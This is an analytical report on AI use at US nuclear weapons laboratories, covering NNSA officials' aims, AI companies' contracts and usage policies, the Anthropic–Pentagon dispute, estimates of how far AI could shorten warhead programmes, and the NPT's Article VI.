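In the Cray era, the government paid for the most advanced computing, and industry found uses for it later. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational science at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a large scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". Williams made the same point in GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, calling federal spending a "rounding error" beside what industry spends on AI. Williams concluded that NNSA must buy commercial technology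 faster than its usual cycle of five to seven years. A critic could conclude that the weapons programme now depends on companies whose products it didn't design.

### Keeping ahead of rivals

"We, in many ways, slept for almost 30 years," NNSA administrator Williams told Salem (2026), in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*. Williams said that after the Cold War, Washington hoped other nuclear powers would slow down too, but Russia, China and North Korea kept advancing. In Williams's account, stewardship was essential but came "at the expense of production".

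This is the officials' best reply to Prager's claim that American modernization fuels an arms race. If Russia and China built up while the United States held back, American restraint did not lead them to hold back too. But "slept" overstates the pause. Beck's own career account includes work on launching the life extension programmes between 1999 and 2004, and the United States kept thousands of warheads throughout. The history also can't show what Russia and China would have done if the United States had built more.

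*From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), from Livermore's policy centre, goes further. It cites the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress set up. The commission reported in 2023 that the country was relying on a smaller version of a mid-20th-century arsenal to face several nuclear rivals, and urged it to do more than replace old systems with modern ones. Beck told the senators that the commission was right about the threats.

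In the written answers, Beck also said that AI could bring NNSA "a continued advantage over U.S. adversaries" in designing and making warheads. Beck listed uses including "design optimization", materials discovery and advanced manufacturing, and called effective use of advanced technology essential to "maintaining U.S. supremacy in the nuclear arena".

Seeking an advantage is a different aim from Lang's, which is to make explosives safer. A safer American explosive makes nobody else's warheads more dangerous, and Americans would be better off if Russia copied it. An advantage lasts only while the other side lacks it, so the country that holds it must keep advancing and the other has a reason to catch up. Critics of the programme have no reason to oppose safer explosives, but they accuse the laboratories of pursuing an advantage.

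Still, Beck's answers are better evidence of what officials want than of what AI does. As a nominee, Beck had not been briefed on much of NNSA's work, and prefaced the remark about advantage with "As I understand it". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Beck had disclosed the use of AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead, but in the answers about AI, Beck said only that NNSA already uses it "to execute its missions". ExchangeMonitor's *Beck confirmed as deputy administrator for defense programs* reports that the Senate later confirmed Beck, so these are now the aims of the official in charge of warheads. Beck had also promised, before any new Nuclear Posture Review, to support whatever additional nuclear capabilities it might call for. When the committee asked whether further reductions should come only through a verifiable agreement with Russia, China and others, Beck left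 the matter to the administration.

Analysts have long guessed at another country's secret projects from the research that led up to them. Mason thinks AI may let scientists skip some of that research, which would leave fewer clues, and expects other countries to publicise their work less than American companies do. Mason said at the OpenAI event that the only protection against surprise is "to just be pushing as hard as we can" and learn from the results what others might do.

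Mason then described URSA, a Los Alamos system that searches the literature, proposes designs and tests them with fast neural networks trained on physics simulations. In a demonstration at the event, it was improving the design of an explosive charge so that its jet would penetrate further. Mason said the charge might be used for mining, and added, "Given this environment, that's what I'll say that it's for."

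Mason is right that a country which ignores these tools will be worse at judging what others can do with them. But the argument includes no criterion for when to stop, since both signs of Chinese progress and the absence of such signs would be reasons to go faster. A Chinese laboratory director who knew as little about Los Alamos could reason the same way. The need to understand what AI can do is also a much stronger justification for experiments than for new warheads.

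### An answer on the arms race

Officials rarely answer disarmament advocates directly. Los Alamos, Livermore and the Department of Energy did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment on Genesis. Those who do speak often address a different fear. "They think we're building Skynet," Webster told Vox, referring to the computer that takes over in the *Terminator* films. Prager and Coghlan object to what people are doing at the laboratories, whether or not machines obey them.

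In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published on the national security website War on the Rocks in September 2026, Williams (2026) wrote that Genesis will help to "improve warhead designs", find new materials and speed up production. NNSA's announcement about Venado a year earlier had not mentioned warhead design. Williams also wants "prompt, precise, and proportional" weapons beyond those already planned, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions.

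Williams accepted that such weapons raise questions about an arms race, but replied that the United States is instead in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China that depends on science and manufacturing. On this argument, if the country can field "bespoke" nuclear weapons quickly, rivals will see little point in trying to get ahead with their own novel weapons.

A government that can make a weapon when it needs one has less reason to make it in advance. President Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review used similar reasoning to argue that better laboratories and factories would let the country keep fewer warheads in reserve. Some arms control advocates could accept a capable weapons complex on those terms. But Williams wants both the capacity and the additional weapons, and proposes no cut in exchange.

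The Cold War also gives little support to the prediction about rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union competed over weapon designs as well as numbers. In 1970 the United States deployed missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets, and the Soviet Union had its own within about five years. Williams may be right that things would go differently now, but the article gives no example of a rival that dropped a weapon because the United States could build one faster. Lang told Vox that it was a mistake to treat AI development as an arms race with China, and preferred to remember the Manhattan Project as a group of scientists from many fields with a common goal.

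### Work outside weapons

When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the OpenAI partnership in January 2025, it gave examples of uses that had little to do with warheads, including new treatments for disease, more plentiful energy, a better protected power grid and basic physics. At the OpenAI event, Budil described a Livermore programme to develop treatments for engineered diseases, in the hope of responding to a new threat within days or weeks. Los Alamos researchers told Vox that AI might help them find heat-resistant materials for fusion reactors. By August 2025, according to NNSA, the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications.

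This civilian use of AI is valuable, and a rule that kept all AI out of the laboratories would end it. But few critics object to cancer research, and it does not justify the weapons work at the same laboratories. The balance between civilian and weapons work can also shift, as it did when Venado's move to the classified network cut off some of its civilian projects. NNSA said at the time that "the plan was always" to move the machine.

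The directors link civilian science to deterrence. At the OpenAI event they cited fusion ignition at Livermore's National Ignition Facility as a signal of American ability in fields relevant to national security. They said the same of the James Webb Space Telescope, because placing and controlling such a craft far from Earth shows a skill with military uses. One of them said that impressive results in AI would serve the same purpose, without any need to discuss "the really scary things that we're doing".

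Williams is plainer still about priorities. "NNSA is a production organization," the administrator told Salem, and has been one since the Manhattan Project.

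## The case made by AI companies

OpenAI describes the weapons laboratories in much gentler terms than Williams does. In its January 2025 statement announcing the Venado deal, OpenAI wrote that the laboratories lead a nuclear security programme aimed at "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". The company said it was "critical" to support this work as part of its commitment to national security. It did not mention designing, certifying or building warheads in the statement.

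### What OpenAI said it was supporting

NNSA has programmes that fit this description. For example, its staff help other countries guard or remove bomb-grade uranium, and look for smuggled nuclear material. But seven months later, Los Alamos listed among Venado's uses the study of how plutonium ages, which bears on how long the pits in American warheads will last. That work helps maintain the US arsenal, and OpenAI's phrase about securing weapons worldwide describes it poorly.

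A believer in deterrence could defend the wording by arguing that reliable American warheads discourage other countries from attacking, so checking the plutonium in them reduces the risk of nuclear war. Prager would say that the same work can raise the risk. OpenAI adopted the deterrence view without acknowledging this objection.

The phrase also misled Gizmodo, whose *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* reported that the whole partnership would focus on reducing the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI had said this only of the laboratories' nuclear security programme, and most of the announcement concerned other work. No official has publicly said that o3 helps design warheads, so the fairest criticism of the statement is that it leaves out the stockpile, which is the laboratories' main business.

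OpenAI also cited the long history of cooperation between government and industry as a reason for the deal. It said that AI was changing geopolitics and that the partnership would let the company "help guide that transformation". It also hoped to extend its safety research. It had already worked with Los Alamos biologists to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and it expected similar work on chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers.

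Safety is a good reason for the laboratories to test a company's model, because the company cannot easily judge whether the model reveals nuclear secrets without help from people who are allowed to know them. But the laboratories can test a model without using it in their own weapons research. Anthropic's safeguards project with NNSA, for example, was separate from the supply of Claude to Livermore.

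### The promise to review uses

OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. Its statement put no other limits on the nuclear work. OpenAI did not say who would carry out the review, what uses would fail it, or whether the company could withdraw the model if it disagreed with the laboratory.

The promise is also weaker because of where the model runs. OpenAI can monitor what people ask ChatGPT because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. At Los Alamos the model runs on the laboratory's own classified machine, so OpenAI knows how staff use it only if the laboratory tells the company. Researchers with clearances could learn a good deal, but they could not legally describe classified work to the public or to colleagues without clearances. If OpenAI has ever refused a use, outsiders would probably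 not hear of it.

Advice on AI safety may not address the critics' concern. If a cleared researcher warned that o3 gives unreliable answers about plutonium, and the laboratory fixed the problem, the model would become more useful to weapons scientists, whatever kind of warhead they were working on.

### Public rules and government contracts

The companies' published rules look stricter. OpenAI's usage policies banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the general military ban. The October 2025 version still forbids customers to use its services to develop weapons, including nuclear ones. Los Alamos scientists use o3 under a separate agreement, whose full terms OpenAI has not published.

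Anthropic's usage policy also forbids the design of weapons, and a 2025 revision named nuclear weapons specifically. The policy lets Anthropic write different restrictions into a contract to suit a government customer's mission and legal powers. When Anthropic explained this exception in 2024, it gave the analysis of foreign intelligence as its example and said that the ban on designing weapons would remain. A year later it listed nuclear deterrence among the fields that Claude would support at Livermore. Maintaining old warheads might fall outside a ban on weapons design, but helping to design a new one would violate it unless Livermore's contract has different terms.

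Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. Its policy on generative AI allows exceptions where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an acceptable use policy in 2025 that bars customers from developing weapons of mass destruction. That July, the company began selling a version of its Grok models to US government agencies.

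AI companies' public usage policies are meant to keep nuclear weapons knowledge from the general public. They do little to restrain a government that already has the weapons and can negotiate its own contract, so a company could fully enforce its policy and still supply its models to U.S. warhead designers.

### The quarrel over Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was the most public test so far of whether a supplier can limit what the US government does with its model. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful use", according to Goutbeek's *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth announced on X that Anthropic was being designated a "supply chain risk". The law behind the designation had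 previously been used against the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement.

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted warhead research. A clause permitting all lawful use would also allow it, since designing nuclear weapons is lawful work for the US government. The Pentagon does not run the weapons laboratories, but they became part of the dispute because President Trump's order also covered other federal agencies.

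The Nation (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, raised the use of AI to help shoot down enemy missiles in a nuclear war. Like command and control, this is a matter of military operations, and a company could accept or refuse it without deciding anything about the nuclear weapons laboratories.

*The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that Anthropic argues companies can and should put safety limits on their products, and that its legal filings called the government's pressure unconstitutional. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was still in a legal battle with the administration in late May. Michael answered that no private firm should decide how the Pentagon uses AI. His objection has some merit, because voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic. A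 critic of nuclear weapons might also feel less comfortable with a company's veto if it blocked a disarmament project.

The government did much more than reject Anthropic's terms, however. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), it could have ended the contract or invited new bids, and the designation may have a chilling effect on other companies. OpenAI hopes to guide the government from the inside, and its staff may still give useful advice at Los Alamos, but any company that considers refusing a use there now knows it could lose much more than one contract.

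### If one company refuses

Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that a buyer who dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another, as the Pentagon did. The same argument applies to the weapons laboratories, which already buy from several technology companies. If OpenAI withdrew, a competitor could probably supply a model of similar quality. The warhead work would continue, and OpenAI would lose whatever influence it had.

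Google's experience supports the argument that one company's refusal does not stop military work on AI. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, chiefly Palantir, and Maven grew into one of the US military's main AI systems. The employees changed Google's policy and kept the company out of Maven for a time, but they did not stop the programme.

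That protest remains better known than any employee dissent over the weapons laboratories. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed a public appeal about the automation of AI research. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of that automation. An engineer could sign the appeal and still have no objection to the company's model running on Venado.

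The argument is weaker if several companies refuse together. Industry is so far ahead of the government in AI that the laboratories could not quickly build an equivalent of o3. They could still download a model with freely available weights and improve it with their own data, so a refusal might leave them with somewhat worse models and delay their work without ending their use of AI. A joint refusal would also be hard to organise, because each company would gain by abandoning it. OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon suggests that one might do so quickly.

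Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, argues that European firms cannot step back from defence work while adversaries are deploying AI, according to The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare*. Mensch was talking about defence in general. The argument needs more support when applied to warheads, because a country that already has thousands of them does not become defenceless if its laboratories work without the newest AI.

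Neither version of the argument addresses objections to taking part, such as those of Nathan Kim and the other Michigan organisers. The argument is also convenient for every supplier, since each can point to the others.

### Jason Pruet

Jason Pruet, a physicist, led the Los Alamos programme that simulates the stockpile without underground tests, and then became founding director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, according to his Speaker Deck profile. He joined OpenAI in 2025.

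In March of that year, while still at the laboratory, he gave its magazine an interview, published as *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman 2025). Five years earlier he had thought of AI as one more useful tool, but he now considered it a fundamental change in how scientists work. His view differed greatly from Mason's, which is that AI is the natural extension of computing. He also said that nobody could predict what a model would do with ten times more computing power, and that all this made him feel "like we're behind."

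Pruet agreed that AI might give a country a decisive strategic advantage. But he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with treating the competition as a traditional arms race, because AI posed enormous risks to everyone and China's leaders were reportedly coming to the same view. He thought new international agreements might be the only way to manage those risks. He was talking about the race to build AI and did not say that the United States should slow its work on warheads, though disarmament advocates could easily quote his remarks against the laboratory.

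He called partnership with industry "the only possible path" because companies were so far ahead and investing so much. Yet he feared that the United States could become a very different country if the government left large scientific machines entirely to business. He wanted the government to build computers for public research, as it had built particle accelerators after the Second World War, and gave Venado as an example of a machine that universities could use. Venado had 2,500 graphics processors, while a typical university had perhaps 50 or 100. Within five months, Los Alamos had announced Venado's move to the classified network.

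Josh Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", writes in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that he works with Pruet on how AI will change the world. On 14 July 2026 Pruet sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems at the Nobel laureates' assembly near Rome. Kimball lists him among the speakers in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), but neither Kimball nor Clarke quotes him. Speakers had eight minutes each, and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted soon afterwards that only a few had published their remarks. The March 2025 interview shows Pruet's thinking before he joined OpenAI, so it would be unfair to treat it as the company's position.

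More than 200 people attended the assembly, including AI experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its Rome Declaration called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for an end to the expansion of arsenals. According to Clarke's summary, the declaration does not mention AI in warhead research, so a company could support the proposed treaty and keep its contract with a weapons laboratory.

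### Whether companies can restrain themselves

A few weeks before the assembly, Oliver Meier argued in a European Leadership Network commentary, *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), that nobody should expect AI companies to prevent nuclear war. He was responding to Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who spoke at the Vatican on 25 May when Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical on AI. Meier thought Olah could have followed the example of the Manhattan Project scientists who warned governments about the bomb. Instead, Olah said that companies face incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that people outside those incentives must press them to do it. Meier saw this as a refusal of responsibility, made worse by Olah's silence on war, and concluded that governments would have to impose rules.

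One seven-minute speech is weak evidence about an industry, and Meier does not discuss the weapons laboratories. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also awkward for him, since he concedes that those scientists failed. But Olah's admission supports Meier's conclusion even if one thinks better of Olah than Meier does. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone*, treats the speech as a warning that governments should heed, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling AI companies "the next tier of risk".

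Nikita Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), written for the European Leadership Network after the assembly, gives companies a larger role. It holds that states bear the main responsibility in nuclear operations because they control the weapons, while developers owe the world transparency, access for testing, and systems that people can monitor and halt. OpenAI could offer all of this for ChatGPT, but it would need the laboratory's permission to do so for a copy of o3 on a classified computer.

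Meier wants the government to regulate the companies, but this raises a similar difficulty at the laboratories because the government is also the companies' customer. When Anthropic tried to restrict the use of its model, the executive branch punished the company. Congress is better placed to set limits, since its committees oversee NNSA and can question officials about classified work.

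## Does AI shorten the time to a new warhead?

Critics fear, and officials promise, that AI will shorten the time it takes to produce a new warhead. So far nobody has published evidence that AI has brought forward the delivery of any warhead. How much time it could save depends on how long each stage takes in a programme that usually lasts more than a decade.

### The stages of a programme

NNSA and the Pentagon take each warhead through numbered phases. A new type goes from Phase 1, a study of concepts, to Phase 7, retirement and dismantlement. The steps for life extensions and modifications are almost the same but are numbered 6.1 to 6.6, because the warhead is already in Phase 6, the long period of production and upkeep. The last new type to reach production was the W88 in 1988, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Life Cycle*. The W93, planned for submarine-launched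 missiles, is the only warhead now going through the full sequence.

Most of the dates below come from *National Nuclear Security Administration Assessments of Nuclear Weapon Acquisitions* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Phase | Work | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept study | Officials match a military need to possible weapons | A future warhead called WXX, under study in spring 2026 |
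| 2 and 2A. Feasibility, then design definition and cost | Designers compare options, choose one and estimate its price | W93: about five years, from May 2022 to fiscal 2027 |
| 3. Development engineering | Engineers develop and test the parts until they settle the design | W80-4: about four years from February 2019 |
| 4 and 5. Production engineering and first production | Factories prepare tools and processes, then build the first unit | W80-4: about four and a half years, if the first unit arrives in September 2027 |
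| 6. Quantity production and upkeep | Factories build the rest, and the laboratories monitor them | W80-4: about six years of production, to 2033 |

The W80-4 extends the life of a cruise missile warhead from 1982 and reuses its pit. Even so, NNSA expects to need more than eight years to get from development engineering to the first unit, and its cost office thought June 2028 was more likely than September 2027. The first W93 should arrive in the mid-2030s, about 13 years after its feasibility study began.

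A third programme, the W87-1, falls between a life extension and a new design. Its newly made pits will follow the design of a warhead already in service, and NNSA calls it a modification. It entered development engineering in May 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads* gave September 2025 as the start of production engineering. But the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* still lists it in development engineering in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so that step is at least a year late. NNSA's administrator nevertheless told Congress in April that the first unit was on track for the early 2030s.

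### What AI could do at each stage

AI could probably save the largest share of time in the early phases, when much of the work is calculation. The codes that simulate a warhead are slow even on the largest computers. A designer can run the full code on a few thousand versions of a design, train a neural network (called a surrogate model) to predict the results, and then use it to evaluate far more versions in seconds each. The designer then checks the most promising ones with the full code. URSA, the Los Alamos system that Mason demonstrated, works roughly this way. The Department of Energy also wants AI agents to set up and run large batches of simulations without help.

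Old test records could help at the same point. A designer who wants to compare a new idea with a device the country once tested may have to find the paper drawings and rebuild the shape by hand. The department wants AI to read the drawings, reconstruct the geometry, divide it into the small cells that a simulation code needs, and link it to the test results. It expects this to cut cataloguing work to about a tenth. There is a separate dispute over whether a design unlike any in the archive would need an explosive test.

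Calculation takes up only part of the five years before development engineering. The Pentagon sets the requirements and may revise them, which can change the schedule. Officials estimate the cost, and others check the estimate. By law, NNSA must ask Congress for authority and money before it designs a new or modified weapon, and the president must approve production. AI might draft the documents faster, but people still have to make these decisions.

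In development engineering, the difficulty shifts from the design to the parts. NNSA rates the readiness of new technologies on a nine-level scale and wants the critical ones to reach level 5 before this phase begins. GAO found that only five of the 42 W80-4 technologies that NNSA's cost office tracked had done so. For the W87-1, the office expected eight of 108 to reach that level. Los Alamos invented an optical device to make detonation safer, but some programmes had to use older technology because the laboratory ran out of time to develop the device.

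The department hopes AI will help here by proposing materials and directing robots to test them. For plutonium purification, it expects AI agents to compress "a months-long development process into just days". That might have saved something like the optical device if discovery was what delayed it. But NNSA officials told GAO that showing a technology works in a laboratory is far easier than developing it for manufacture. GAO adds that programmes may set optimistic schedules because a site has already made some parts on a small scale for testing. Even if AI produces a promising sample in days, most of the development for manufacture remains.

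Designers and factories consult each other often during production engineering. For one component of the B61-12 bomb, staff at NNSA's Kansas City plant went through several versions of the tooling before they could certify the part. An AI system that had data on both the design and the factory's machines might warn a designer early that a shape would be hard to make. The department also wants to use AI to cut planning and documentation time by more than half at hazardous sites, the use that worries Tri-Valley CAREs. With either tool, engineers would still need physical tests to learn how a part responds to heat, vibration and age.

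### What officials have promised

On 1 December 2025, a week after the Genesis order, NNSA issued a request for information to AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks. NNSA (2025) said its mission included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as well as work against proliferation. It wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering" and asked for replies by 23 January. It did not say which timelines it meant to shorten, or by how much.

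Los Alamos has made a broader promise in an undated fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*. The laboratory said that a national programme built on its work would bring acceleration "across all aspects of the weapons design, experiment, and production phases". It also proposed using its weapons test data to build its own "frontier-class" models, a more ambitious plan than running o3 on Venado. Critics can fairly quote the sheet as a statement of intent, but it is a weak forecast because it contains no figures, and the laboratory uses it to ask for "sustained investment" in Los Alamos and lists a government affairs adviser in Washington as the contact.

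Williams, the NNSA administrator, has pressed the agency to move faster but was more careful in the War on the Rocks article. Williams wrote that warhead development "is measured in years" and that no "silver bullet" was likely to reconcile this with the wish to field new weapons quickly. Williams still expects AI to bring that goal "far closer to reality" and cites Aires Tide as evidence.

### Aires Tide

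Aires Tide is an 11-foot cone with instruments that record the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several of the vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years or so. That is about five times faster. NNSA (2026) put the speedup at seven times, but the two figures may measure different things. Neither organisation has published its comparison in detail.

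The team used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors and power connections, and to improve how it withstands heat and stress. According to Williams, the AI was a commercial frontier model with safeguards adjusted for national security work, so the laboratories have now publicly used such a model in weapons engineering. The team then printed the metal fuselage as seven nested pieces in a single print that took less than six days.

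It is hard to tell how much of the time saved came from the AI rather than the printer. The Kansas City plant had already printed a flight body for ReDX, a Los Alamos series of tests on suborbital rockets. Kansas City National Security Campus' *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket* explains that industry usually forges such bodies, with long lead times. Printing removes that wait whether or not AI designed the part. A fair test of the AI would compare two teams with the same printer, only one of which had the model. Nobody has reported such a test.

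The flight tests were also modest. On 19 May Sandia dropped a half-size version from a balloon at 32,000 feet. It fell far more slowly than a warhead on a long-range missile, which re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometres a second. Printed parts in a real warhead must meet more requirements. The W80-4 will be the first weapon in the stockpile to contain them, and its engineers must show that they will last and will not react badly with the materials around them.

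Still, Aires Tide addresses a real cause of delay, because warhead programmes often have to wait for flight data. The W80-4 team needed flight tests before the Air Force had prototypes of the new cruise missile, so it used an aeroplane to imitate the missile's flight. The W93 team did not expect flight data from its new re-entry body, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, until March 2027, and had to rely on models in the meantime. *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes how Sandia National Laboratories launched a small research rocket to collect vibration data for the W93. Cheap vehicles that take weeks to build could supply more flight data.

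AI could not replace the missiles and re-entry bodies, which the Air Force and Navy are developing on their own schedules. The W87-1 is meant for the Sentinel missile, which the Air Force said in January 2024 would cost almost 40% more than planned and arrive two years late. Designing the warhead faster would not get the missile built sooner.

### An illustration: design five times faster

Suppose a warhead programme takes 15 years, design and analysis take up a quarter of that time, and AI makes this work five times faster. Design and analysis then take nine months instead of 3.75 years, and the programme finishes three years early. Even if AI made this work instant, the programme would still take 11.25 years.

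If a programme lasts *T* years and spends a share *s* of that time on design, AI that makes design *k* times faster saves *T* × *s* × (1 − 1/*k*) years. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

The one-quarter share for design is invented, and no public source gives the real figure. The W93's dates allow a rough estimate if the whole period before development engineering counts as design.

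| Case | Total | Time on design | Saved if five times faster | Saved if instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented share of a quarter | 15 years | 3.75 years | 3 years | 3.75 years |
| W93, all work before development engineering | 13 years | 5 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| Invented share of a half | 15 years | 7.5 years | 6 years | 7.5 years |

The W93 row overstates AI's effect in one way, because it assumes that officials would also approve budgets five times faster. It also omits the design work that continues in later phases. At a review in December 2022, the W87-1 team found that components such as the warhead's system cables were not mature enough, and engineers had to redesign some of them significantly. The last row accounts for more of this later design work.

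Saving three or four years would matter to both sides. It would bring the first W93 forward from about 2035 to 2031 or 2032, which fits Williams's aim of fielding weapons in time to influence adversaries. But this estimate is right only if design is holding up the rest of the programme.

### Waiting for factories

Factories and suppliers have caused much of the delay in recent programmes. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that the first refurbished W76, a submarine missile warhead, arrived in September 2008, a year late, after NNSA spent $69 million on problems in making a classified material called Fogbank. In 2019 engineers found a fault in a bought-in part shared by the B61-12 and an upgrade to the W88. Both programmes were delayed, and replacing the part added about $850 million to their combined cost. Better record searches might help recover an old production method if it was written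 down, but they would not have fixed the faulty parts.

The new warheads depend on plutonium pit factories that are behind schedule. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Energy Department said the W87-1 and W93 were "setting the pace and quantity for pit production now", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets*. National policy is to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In 2024, NNSA expected Los Alamos to reach its goal by the end of fiscal 2032, four years later than it had estimated in 2021, and Savannah River to do so as late as 2038.

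The second stage of each warhead needs uranium parts, and the plant in Tennessee that will make them has also been delayed. In December 2024 the Department of Energy moved the plant's completion date to January 2032 and raised its cost to $10.35 billion. The department blamed labour shortages, late equipment and its own "overly optimistic assumptions", among other causes. Williams now hopes to have the plant running sooner. If AI brought the first W93 forward to 2031, the warhead could still be ready before the plant. In that case, NNSA would have to make the uranium parts in a building from the Manhattan Project.

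A first unit needs only one pit, so the production rate matters more for the size of the arsenal than for the first delivery. Making 300 new pits would take ten years at 30 a year and less than four years at 80. NNSA's February memorandum showed that officials are trying to raise the rate. *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026) set a target of at least 100 pits at Los Alamos by the end of 2028. A draft environmental study in April considered up to 80 a year there and 125 at Savannah River. AI may help with plutonium chemistry and safety documents, but most of the increase would have to come from buildings, equipment and trained staff. For people worried mainly about a larger arsenal, these plans matter more than Venado.

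### Speed without AI

NNSA is also buying speed in ordinary ways. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, described the effort for the Arms Control Association's magazine from budget papers and recent legislation, and did not credit AI with any of it. The figures are for fiscal 2027, compared with the year before:

| Programme | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
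| Rapid and advanced capabilities | $305 million | $499 million |
| W87-1 | $649 million | $913 million |
| W93 | $807 million | $1.1 billion |
| Plutonium pit production | $3.4 billion | $4.9 billion |

By comparison, a 2025 law gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its work with AI. That figure understates the agency's AI spending, because its $910 million request for simulation and computing also pays for machines that run AI. Liang's report doesn't mention AI, which is weak evidence by itself because a short news report need not mention every tool. But the omission is consistent with the budget papers, which attribute faster delivery mainly to money, factories and new procedures.

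The rapid capabilities programme has the most ambitious target. Congress ordered it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, and it absorbs older efforts. Williams told the House that a team formed in 2025 would demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver weapons fit for service within another two. Four years is less than a third of the W93's schedule, a much larger reduction than any in the illustration. Williams attributed the speed to a quicker route than the usual phases, and mentioned AI only later, when discussing supercomputers. The programme seems to include a bomb against buried targets, the WXX and a future warhead for submarines.

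NNSA has moved at about this speed before. The Pentagon announced the B61-13, a more powerful version of the B61-12 bomb, in October 2023, and NNSA finished the first one in May 2025, almost a year early. It was built on the production line already making the B61-12. Neither GAO nor Williams attributed the speed to AI.

If the rapid capabilities team also starts from existing parts, it will avoid most of the wait for new pits and uranium components. Design and analysis would then take up a larger share of a shorter schedule, so AI could affect the delivery date more than it can for the W93. AI may therefore speed up variants of existing weapons more than warheads with new nuclear components. A first demonstration could come as early as 2027, and it would be more informative about AI than Aires Tide if NNSA explains which parts of the work the model did.

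## Does the work conflict with Article VI of the NPT?

A critic can argue that the United States promised decades ago to give up this kind of work, even if AI saves no time because factories will set the pace of the next warheads. Officials answer that it made no such promise. Both sides rely on Article VI of the NPT, a single 48-word sentence.

### What the sentence requires

Article VI commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" for "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and for "nuclear disarmament" (full text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It also commits them to negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces as well. These duties apply to all 191 parties, though only five of them have nuclear weapons.

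International law partly defines what negotiating in good faith requires. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held in 1969 that states with a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful, which they fail to do if they insist on their own positions without considering any change. In 1957 an arbitration tribunal listed unjustified breaks in talks and abnormal delays among the signs of bad faith. Both rulings concern conduct in negotiations, so they give little guidance about a state that behaves well in talks while its laboratories design its next weapon.

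The phrase "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, and the treaty sets no timetable for disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarmament*, people at the time expected progress as international conditions allowed. A government can therefore always argue that conditions do not yet allow progress.

The treaty doesn't define "nuclear arms race" either. States can race over the quality of weapons as well as their number. In 1978 a special session of the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus on a disarmament programme that included an end to the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons. The United States joined that consensus, so it would struggle to argue that an arms race is only about numbers. But the programme described agreements that states still had to negotiate.

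Article VI does not ban designing, improving or making nuclear weapons. The drafters could have included such a ban, since in Article II the states without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture" them. For the five nuclear-weapon states, an end to manufacture appears only in the preamble, as a goal for a later disarmament treaty.

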